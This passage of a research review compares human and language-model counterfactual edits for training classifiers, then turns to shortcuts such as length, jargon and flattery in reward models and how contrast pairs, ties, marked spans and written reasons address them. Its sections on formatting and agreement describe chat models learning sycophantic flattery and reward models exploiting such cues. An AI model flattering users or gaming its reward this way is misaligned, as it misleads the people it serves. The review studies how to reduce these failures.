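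| Originals and automatic edits, best system | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Originals and automatic edits, worst system | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals only, same total | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

Human edits beat all four systems on every test, including with three other classifiers. Automatic edits improved on originals alone in only 8 of the 48 comparisons in Kaushik and colleagues' results, and never on Amazon, although they write that this happened often. On Amazon, BERT scored 18 points lower with the worst system's edits than with originals alone.

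Polyjuice (2021) was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to make a requested type of change, such as adding a negation. Its edits didn't target a particular label, so somebody had to label each one afterwards. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves text to guide GPT-3's edits, left Polyjuice out of its comparison for this reason.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the rule that edits should be minimal. Its method rewrote more of each review while keeping it similar to the original, and in some settings this made better training data than human edits. Larger edits could add the variety that Huang and colleagues found lacking in human edits, but they also change more words unrelated to the label.

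### One pipeline, step by step

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used GPT-3 to edit NLI premises:

1. Researchers select SNLI pairs that are ambiguous for a model, because earlier work suggested that such pairs make better training data.
2. A parser splits the premise into phrases, and a program blanks out one phrase at a time.
3. GPT-3 receives the premise with its blank, the hypothesis and a new target label, and fills in the blank. Nobody knows in advance which phrase matters, so the program tries them all.
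4. Simple rules discard answers that copy the prompt or repeat the premise or hypothesis. They also discard edits that rely on a negation word or on heavy word overlap.
5. DeBERTa, already trained on NLI, checks the remaining edits.
6. A smaller model trains on the originals and the surviving edits.

If *P* is the old premise, *P′* the new one, *H* the hypothesis and *l′* the target label, the check in step 5 calculates

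Δ = *p*(*l′* | *P′*, *H*) − *p*(*l′* | *P*, *H*)

and keeps edits for which Δ is large. Suppose the premise is "A woman is reading on a train", the hypothesis is "The woman is asleep", and the target is entailment. GPT-3 might replace "is reading" with "is napping". If DeBERTa's probability of entailment rises from 0.02 to 0.95, Δ is 0.93 and the edit survives. "Asleep", which often signals contradiction in SNLI, now appears once with each label.

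Crowdworkers labelled 510 of the finished edits, and 83.1% had the target label, compared with 82.6% of the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. GPT-3 was better than people at turning contradictions into entailments (92.4% against 82.3%) but worse at turning neutral pairs into contradictions (76.2% against 86.1%). People can easily write a contradiction by adding a "not", which the rules in step 4 forbid.

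The next table shows how RoBERTa-large performed when Chen and colleagues trained it on 100,000 SNLI pairs with each kind of edit added. The last row gives the percentage of human-edited pairs for which the model labelled both versions correctly, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Test | SNLI only | With human edits | With GPT-3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard subset | 82.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
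| HANS | 65.8 | 65.5 | 70.1 |
| Stress tests (distracting or noisy text) | 69.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| MultiNLI, hard subset (matched) | 78.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| QNLI (pairs made from questions and answers) | 73.4 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Human-edited pairs, both versions | 59.1 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

GPT-3's edits did better than human edits even on the human-edited pairs, where the human training edits had the advantage of sharing the same editing habits. But GPT-3's edits added about 65,000 examples, and the human edits only 8,330. Across the seven robustness tests, the human edits raised average accuracy by 3.0 points and GPT-3's by 5.1, so the human edits achieved more than half the gain with about an eighth of the data. Each extra edit helps less as a dataset grows, so this doesn't prove that a human edit is worth more. DeBERTa chose which of GPT-3's edits to keep, so some of their gain may also come from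 what DeBERTa had learned from its own training data.

### Harmful language

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues compared human edits with edits from Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They assumed that every model edit had reversed the label, whereas the earlier teams that collected the human edits had checked theirs. As training data, ChatGPT's edits were nearly as good as the human ones, while the other two models' edits were much worse.

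Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each model for each task. Across all models, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits failed to reverse the label. ChatGPT failed less often, on 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. In one failure, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing". The new sentence is still a generalisation about the sexes, but it was labelled harmless in the training data.

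Differences between the two tasks may explain ChatGPT's uneven results. The sexism task only required making sexist posts harmless, while half of the hate speech task was to make harmless posts hateful, which ChatGPT sometimes refused to do. ChatGPT also changed more of each post than people did, editing about 12 tokens compared with 2 for sexism and 15 compared with 7 for hate speech.

A close second place is a good result for data with so many wrong labels, and checking the labels would probably narrow the gap. Checking helped in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Accuracy on edited test pairs was 62.8% without edits in training, 68.7% with unvalidated edits from a prompted language model, and 74.6% with validated edits.

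ChatGPT often classified posts better than the models trained on any of the edits. There is still a reason to use it to write training data, because a small classifier is cheaper to run on millions of posts. The older test sets may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, since it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its launch.

### Tests with newer models

*iFlip* adds a feedback loop to the pipeline. A language model edits a text, and a trained classifier predicts the new label. If the predicted label isn't the target, the language model gets feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced its prediction, and tries again for up to five rounds.

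The table compares BERT's accuracy after training with these edits and with human ones. The language models are OLMo2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Their columns show the best result from six kinds of feedback for each test, which slightly inflates their results. For the MultiNLI row, the training edits changed hypotheses.

| Test | No edits | Human edits | OLMo2 edits | Llama 3.3 edits |
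|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.9 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.0 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Film-review snippets | 67.4 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| MultiNLI | 34.9 | 52.1 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| Human-edited hypotheses | 33.9 | 57.0 | 36.9 | 41.1 |
| Human-edited premises | 33.4 | 50.9 | 33.0 | 33.9 |

The paper describes the human edits as marginally better, which is fair for sentiment, but in NLI they led by 15 to 17 points. Shared editing habits could explain part of the lead in the last two rows but not the lead on MultiNLI.

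The column without edits is a poor baseline because its BERT scored only 40.9% on ordinary SNLI pairs, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and had fewer training examples than the others. The result therefore shows that a nearly untrained NLI model learned much more from human edits than from these language models' edits. It doesn't contradict the *DISCO* result, which came from a well-trained model and many more edits.

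### Can a model remove a shortcut it relies on itself?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may share the shortcuts they are supposed to remove. An editing model that associates "no" with contradiction might add "no" whenever it writes a contradiction, as crowdworkers did. The classifier that filters the edits can also preserve a shortcut by rejecting the examples that would correct it.

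One of the failures listed in *iFlip* looks like a case of this. The language model had to edit a premise to contradict the hypothesis "The girl is outside". It put the girl inside, playing with a scooter, which does contradict the hypothesis. But the BERT classifier labeled the pair neutral, so the model kept editing, and when a later version had her riding the scooter indoors, BERT labeled it entailment. In SNLI, 79% of hypotheses containing "is outside" are entailments, and BERT was probably relying on that pattern. Changing the prediction is the right goal for explaining classifiers, which is part of *iFlip*'s purpose, but removing shortcuts requires a filter that is better at the task than the classifier it helps to train.

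*Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) also found that the quality of a model's edits was limited by how well it performed the task. On sentiment, where language models reached about 93% accuracy, their edits raised a smaller model's accuracy by about 11 points. On relation extraction, where they performed much worse, their edits lowered it by 4 points.

A model doesn't have to be free of shortcuts to be useful, though. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* describes how repeated editing can correct early mistakes without any human edits:

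1. A model learns to label reviews from a single sentence, which it chooses itself.
2. A program replaces that sentence with one from a review with the opposite label, and reverses the label.
3. A new model trains on the original and edited reviews, and the process repeats.

Suppose the genuine evidence predicts the label 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time. Let *α* be the share of reviews in which the model chooses the shortcut by mistake. Under the paper's assumptions, the two signals predict the label in the combined data with these probabilities:

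- genuine evidence: 0.5*α* + 0.9(1 − *α*)
- shortcut: 0.5(1 − *α*) + 0.85*α*

If *α* is 0.27, the probabilities are 79% and 59%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 20, so the next model should choose the shortcut less often. But if *α* is above about 0.53, the shortcut becomes the better predictor, and further rounds can make things worse.

In tests on beer and hotel reviews, the sentences the model selected matched human highlights more closely after several rounds. Agreement rose from 56.0% to 93.6% for comments on a beer's smell, but only from 55.8% to 56.0% for comments on a hotel's cleanliness. These figures are averages of three runs, which sometimes differed widely. The better agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether accuracy improved on reviews from other sources.

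Researchers can also design the edits around shortcuts they already know. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* starts by scoring each pair of neighbouring words *w* for each label *l*:

log(count of *w* with *l*) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*))

"Nobody is" scores 8.26 for contradiction because it occurs 1,784 times in SNLI, always with that label. "In the" is far more common but scores only about 2.4 because it barely helps predict the label. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premises of pairs that contain high-scoring phrases and leaves the hypotheses unchanged. For example, "tall human" had appeared only in neutral pairs, so the model made the man in one premise tall, which turned "A tall human standing" into an entailment.

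Leaving the hypothesis unchanged limits the damage that the editing model's shortcuts can do, as long as the new label is correct. Two language models had to approve every edit. After training, a small ELECTRA model labelled both versions correctly for 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on SNLI fell by only a point. However, the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and there was no comparison with human edits. One of the two judges was also GPT-5 mini, the model that wrote the edits, which could easily miss its own mistakes.

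### When a model writes and a person checks

Crowdworkers can also check examples written by a model instead of writing their own. For WANLI, a dataset from 2022, Alisa Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write new NLI pairs modelled on ambiguous existing ones, and crowdworkers then labelled them. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on about 100,000 pairs from either WANLI or SNLI. Training on WANLI gave a higher score on HANS (89.4% against 65.8%) but a lower one on the stress tests (56.5% against 69.5%). Adding the *DISCO* edits to WANLI raised the stress-test score to 68.6% and lowered the HANS score by only 2 points, so the two kinds of data seem to complement each other.

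In this arrangement, the person mainly contributes the correct label. The failures of ChatGPT's hate speech edits show how much that label can matter. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, even three checks cost less than writing one revision.

Checking labels doesn't make the edits more varied. ChatGPT often made sexist posts harmless by deleting the gender words, as human editors had, so even correctly labelled edits could lead to the same false alarms. Somebody has to notice the pattern and ask for a different kind of edit.

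### Crowdworkers who use language models

A researcher who pays for human edits may receive a model's edits anyway. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise 16 medical abstracts. It estimated, using keystroke records and a classifier that detects synthetic text, that workers had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries. It warns that workers are likely to do the same on any writing task whose instructions they can paste into a chatbot.

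Editing a review and explaining a label are tasks of this kind. Highlighting is probably safer, because a worker who asks a chatbot for the important words still has to find and mark them. The estimate comes from one small task in 2023, and the share could differ considerably for short edits or with today's chatbots.

The best-known human data, e-SNLI and the edits of Kaushik and colleagues, appeared years before ChatGPT, so the comparisons that use those edits do involve human work.

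A new comparison of human and model edits would be harder to trust because crowdworkers may use chatbots. If many of the "human" edits came from a chatbot, the two sets would look alike, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that models edit as well as people. If workers ask one language model to check another's edits, any shortcut the two models share could go unnoticed. Keystroke records can reveal when a worker pastes in a block of text, but not when the worker types out a chatbot's answer.

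## Does the same approach work for the preference data used to train chat models?

Chat models learn partly from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. From this data, they can learn to treat length, formatting and flattery as shortcuts, and contrast pairs written by language models have weakened some of these shortcuts. Marked spans and written reasons have led to better answers, but the main studies of these methods did not test directly whether they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

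### What a choice leaves out

A reward model learns to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r_A* − *r_B*)).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The chat model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the chat model itself, scoring each answer based on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began.

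When a person chooses an answer that is both more accurate and longer than the alternative, the choice doesn't show which feature mattered, just as the label "negative" doesn't show whether "dull" or "horror" was the reason for it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise argues that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

A shortcut can do more harm in a chat model than in a classifier. A sentiment classifier with a shortcut mislabels some of the reviews it receives. Reinforcement learning trains a chat model to produce answers that score highly, so the model can learn to put the shortcut in every answer.

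### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three preference datasets. They compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning to see how much of the reward gain remained. They also replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. For the win rates, language models judged the trained models' answers against the starting model's.

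| Source of the preferences | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing answers to questions (WebGPT) | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on a technical question site (Stack) | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| A language model (RLCD) | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The learned reward did no better than counting words, but the judges weren't choosing answers on length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained with length as its reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it became more descriptive instead.

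Balancing the WebGPT data by length changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some loss is normal when a shortcut still works in the test data, as it did for classifiers trained on edits, but a loss this large suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. A form of data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

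### Formatting, jargon and agreement

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, such as a list or more jargon. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

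The disagreement was lowest for lists, at 12.6%. Reward models strongly favour lists, but people usually preferred them too, so this looks more like a real preference than a shortcut. Jargon is a better example of a shortcut. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have exaggerated.

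Agreement with the user is a different problem, because raters themselves can favour it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation or both strengthen this behaviour.

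If a rater chooses an answer because it is flattering, a reward model that learns to favor flattery has learned the rater's preference correctly. Highlights or reasons from that rater would describe the preference more precisely but wouldn't correct it. To correct it, someone would have to judge the answers by another standard, such as whether their claims are true.

Reward models can learn shortcuts that clearly don't reflect people's preferences. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examined two human preference datasets and found that reward models memorised cues such as which language model had written an answer. On new pairs of answers, the reward models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and compliance.

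Test data can have artifacts too. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in one part of RewardBench2, nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length and formatting, mostly in the rejected answers. A reward model could therefore score well there by rating long answers lower.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts with contrast pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement.

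They attribute the increases to overcorrection. Their design makes this likely because the added feature appears only in losing answers, so a reward model can learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. Crowdworkers' edits to sexist posts had a similar problem with gender words.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by labelling some pairs as ties. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

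1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy.
2. It improves a weak answer or spoils a strong one in a single attribute, and the better version wins.
3. A program puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither answers it.
4. A filter keeps the pairs that an existing reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

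If *p* is the predicted probability that the first answer wins, a tie adds the loss −½[ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*)]. This is lowest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5, and rises to 1.20 when *p* is 0.9. The loss therefore penalizes a reward model that prefers the longer answer even when both answers are paired with an unrelated question. The printed formula subtracts the tie term, which must be a mistake because it would reward the model for separating tied answers.

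The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. In this version, the open model Gemma 3 replaced Gemini. RewardBench tests which of two answers a reward model prefers, and reWordBench changes the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative drop |
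|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 | 26% |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 22% |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 20% |

Crome's lead over the ordinary model grows from 4.5 points to 7.9 after rewording, so it is more robust as well as more accurate. Its lead over RRM grows only from 2.6 to 3.2, so most of that lead comes from better general accuracy.

Training on the quality pairs alone did worse than every version that added ties. Srivastava and colleagues point out that improving an attribute such as clarity can also change an answer's length, so a quality pair can itself contain a shortcut. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses ties by how much each one affects reliance on spurious features.

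Crome doesn't need a list of shortcuts, which is an advantage over the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues. *DynaCF* (2026) criticises many existing methods for depending on such lists. But Crome relies on a language model to supply a correct list of what makes an answer good. The original preferences, from the UltraFeedback dataset, also came from a language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about feedback from people.

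### Marked spans

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers read answers to factual questions and identified three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive spans, false or unverifiable spans, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind, so that a false sentence lowers the reward at that sentence and not just for the whole answer.

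Marking one answer took about 6 minutes, as long as ranking four answers to the same question. Workers earned $1.65 for either task. They rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of a span but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained factual errors.

A T5 model trained on the marked spans made fewer errors of both kinds than one trained on rankings. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. People preferred its answers overall in 61 of 200 comparisons (30.5%) and the other model's in 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be chance.

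The researchers did not test for shortcuts, but one of their experiments is relevant to answer length. When they removed the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 tokens to 179, because the model copied large parts of its source passages, which made its answers look complete. Training on spans marked as irrelevant had evidently limited this copying. A single overall score could do the same only if the reward model learned to penalize padding without labels showing where it was.

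*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) combines text spans marked by people with edits made by a model. Annotators marked what they liked and disliked in an answer and ticked reasons from a list. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote one disliked span at a time, and each training pair ranked a new version above the one before it. In human evaluations, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary preference choices. That gap implies that the first model would win about 73% of comparisons with the second.

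The ratings are imprecise because they come from 263 comparisons among seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The rating was still 1620 when the researchers cut the number of pairs to match, so having more pairs isn't the main explanation for the gap. But the two models were also trained with different losses, and the researchers again didn't test for shortcuts.

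Marking spans added only 9% to the annotators' time (455 seconds per pair of answers instead of 419). CH-Wang and colleagues cite Zaidan and colleagues' film-review study as a similar result, but highlighting slowed the annotators in that study far more. Comparing two long answers is already slow, so highlighting adds proportionally less time. The extra time may therefore be easier to justify for preference data than for sentiment labels.

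### Written reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, attached a reason to each preference, but language models wrote the reasons. The training loss adds a term to DPO:

*L* = *L_DPO* − *γ* ln *p*(reason | prompt, preference).

The model learns the preference and also learns to explain it afterwards. The preference doesn't have to depend on the reason, as in self-rationalisation when the label comes first.

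On a dataset called Orca, DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o. DPO with reasons needed about 3,000, and with more data its win rate rose above 66%.

Just and colleagues also report that reasons reduce the bias towards long answers. Average output length fell from 2,066 to 1,299 on UltraFeedback and from 2,021 to 364 on Orca. The UltraFeedback drop could reflect a weaker shortcut, because the preferred answers there were longer than the rejected ones. In Orca the preferred answers were shorter, so a length shortcut would have favoured short answers. The researchers observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons praised conciseness. The reasons may therefore have just taught the model to be brief, which would be a problem when a good answer has to be long.

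The content of the reasons mattered. A model trained on reasons shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the real ones, and a model trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%. These effects are much larger than those in most classifier experiments with shuffled explanations. However, neither model was compared with ordinary DPO, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would come from adding any text, whatever its content.

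Some newer reward models write a judgement before giving their verdict. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), two language models wrote eight judgements of each example, and training rewarded good reasoning as well as a correct verdict. The method discards examples on which all eight verdicts are wrong. If the two models share a shortcut, the discarded examples may be the ones on which it gives the wrong verdict.

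### The format affects the feedback

What annotators see also affects how useful their feedback is. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed people wrong answers from GPT-3.5 with explanations in five formats. People wrote 1,045 pieces of feedback, locating each error and suggesting a correction. GPT-3.5 then revised its explanation and answered again. The table shows the percentage of these answers that became correct.

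| Format of the explanation | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentences quoted from the passage | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Quotes, each followed by an inference | 38.3 | 20.4 |
| Step-by-step plan with fixed operations | 38.6 | 8.7 |
| Smaller questions and answers | 36.5 | 14.3 |
| Tree of yes/no questions | 37.5 | 17.1 |

Annotators found it easiest to comment on plain quotes, but that feedback was the least effective on general questions. Choosing a format by annotators' preference could therefore produce less useful feedback. Quotes with inferences did well on both kinds of question, perhaps because they show which evidence the model used and what it concluded from it. But the study used the feedback only to repair individual answers, so it doesn't show which format would produce the best training data.

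Extra context seems to help with ordinary choices. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labels improved a reward model by 1.1 points when annotators also saw notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models.

### Does the training method matter?

Choosing a more robust training method would be simpler than collecting richer feedback. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred answers, DPO learns from pairs of answers, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. The researchers used no human feedback. They planted a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data and trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

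The table shows average accuracy in per cent, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then in 90%.

| Planted pattern in the preferred answers | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: result is always 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
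| Questions on a passage: found late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO were better at maths, and fine-tuning was usually better on passages. DPO was the most stable, never losing more than 3 points on any task. That may be because it changed the models less. DPO made one pass through the data, while fine-tuning made three at nearly seven times the learning rate.

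The common-word and date patterns hardly affected accuracy, but this doesn't show that the models didn't learn them. A chat model can add a needless date to a correct answer and still be right, so counting needless dates would be a more direct test. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model fell the most when it was fine-tuned on "no answer", from 47.2% to 7.0%.

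### What has not carried over yet

These studies omit several checks that changed the conclusions about classifiers. In sentiment classification, random highlights often worked as well as human ones, but neither study of marked spans tested random spans for comparison. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why such a control matters, although it concerns an agent's actions rather than text. Adding reasons to the preference loss raised people's ratings from 33.1% to 65.4%, but regularisation without reasons reached 68.3%.

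Language models generated all the contrast pairs here, so we don't know whether people would write better ones, as they did for hate speech. These studies also did not compare richer feedback with ordinary choices as the dataset grew to hundreds of thousands of pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark only 277 answers, and in NLI, edits lost their advantage as the dataset grew.
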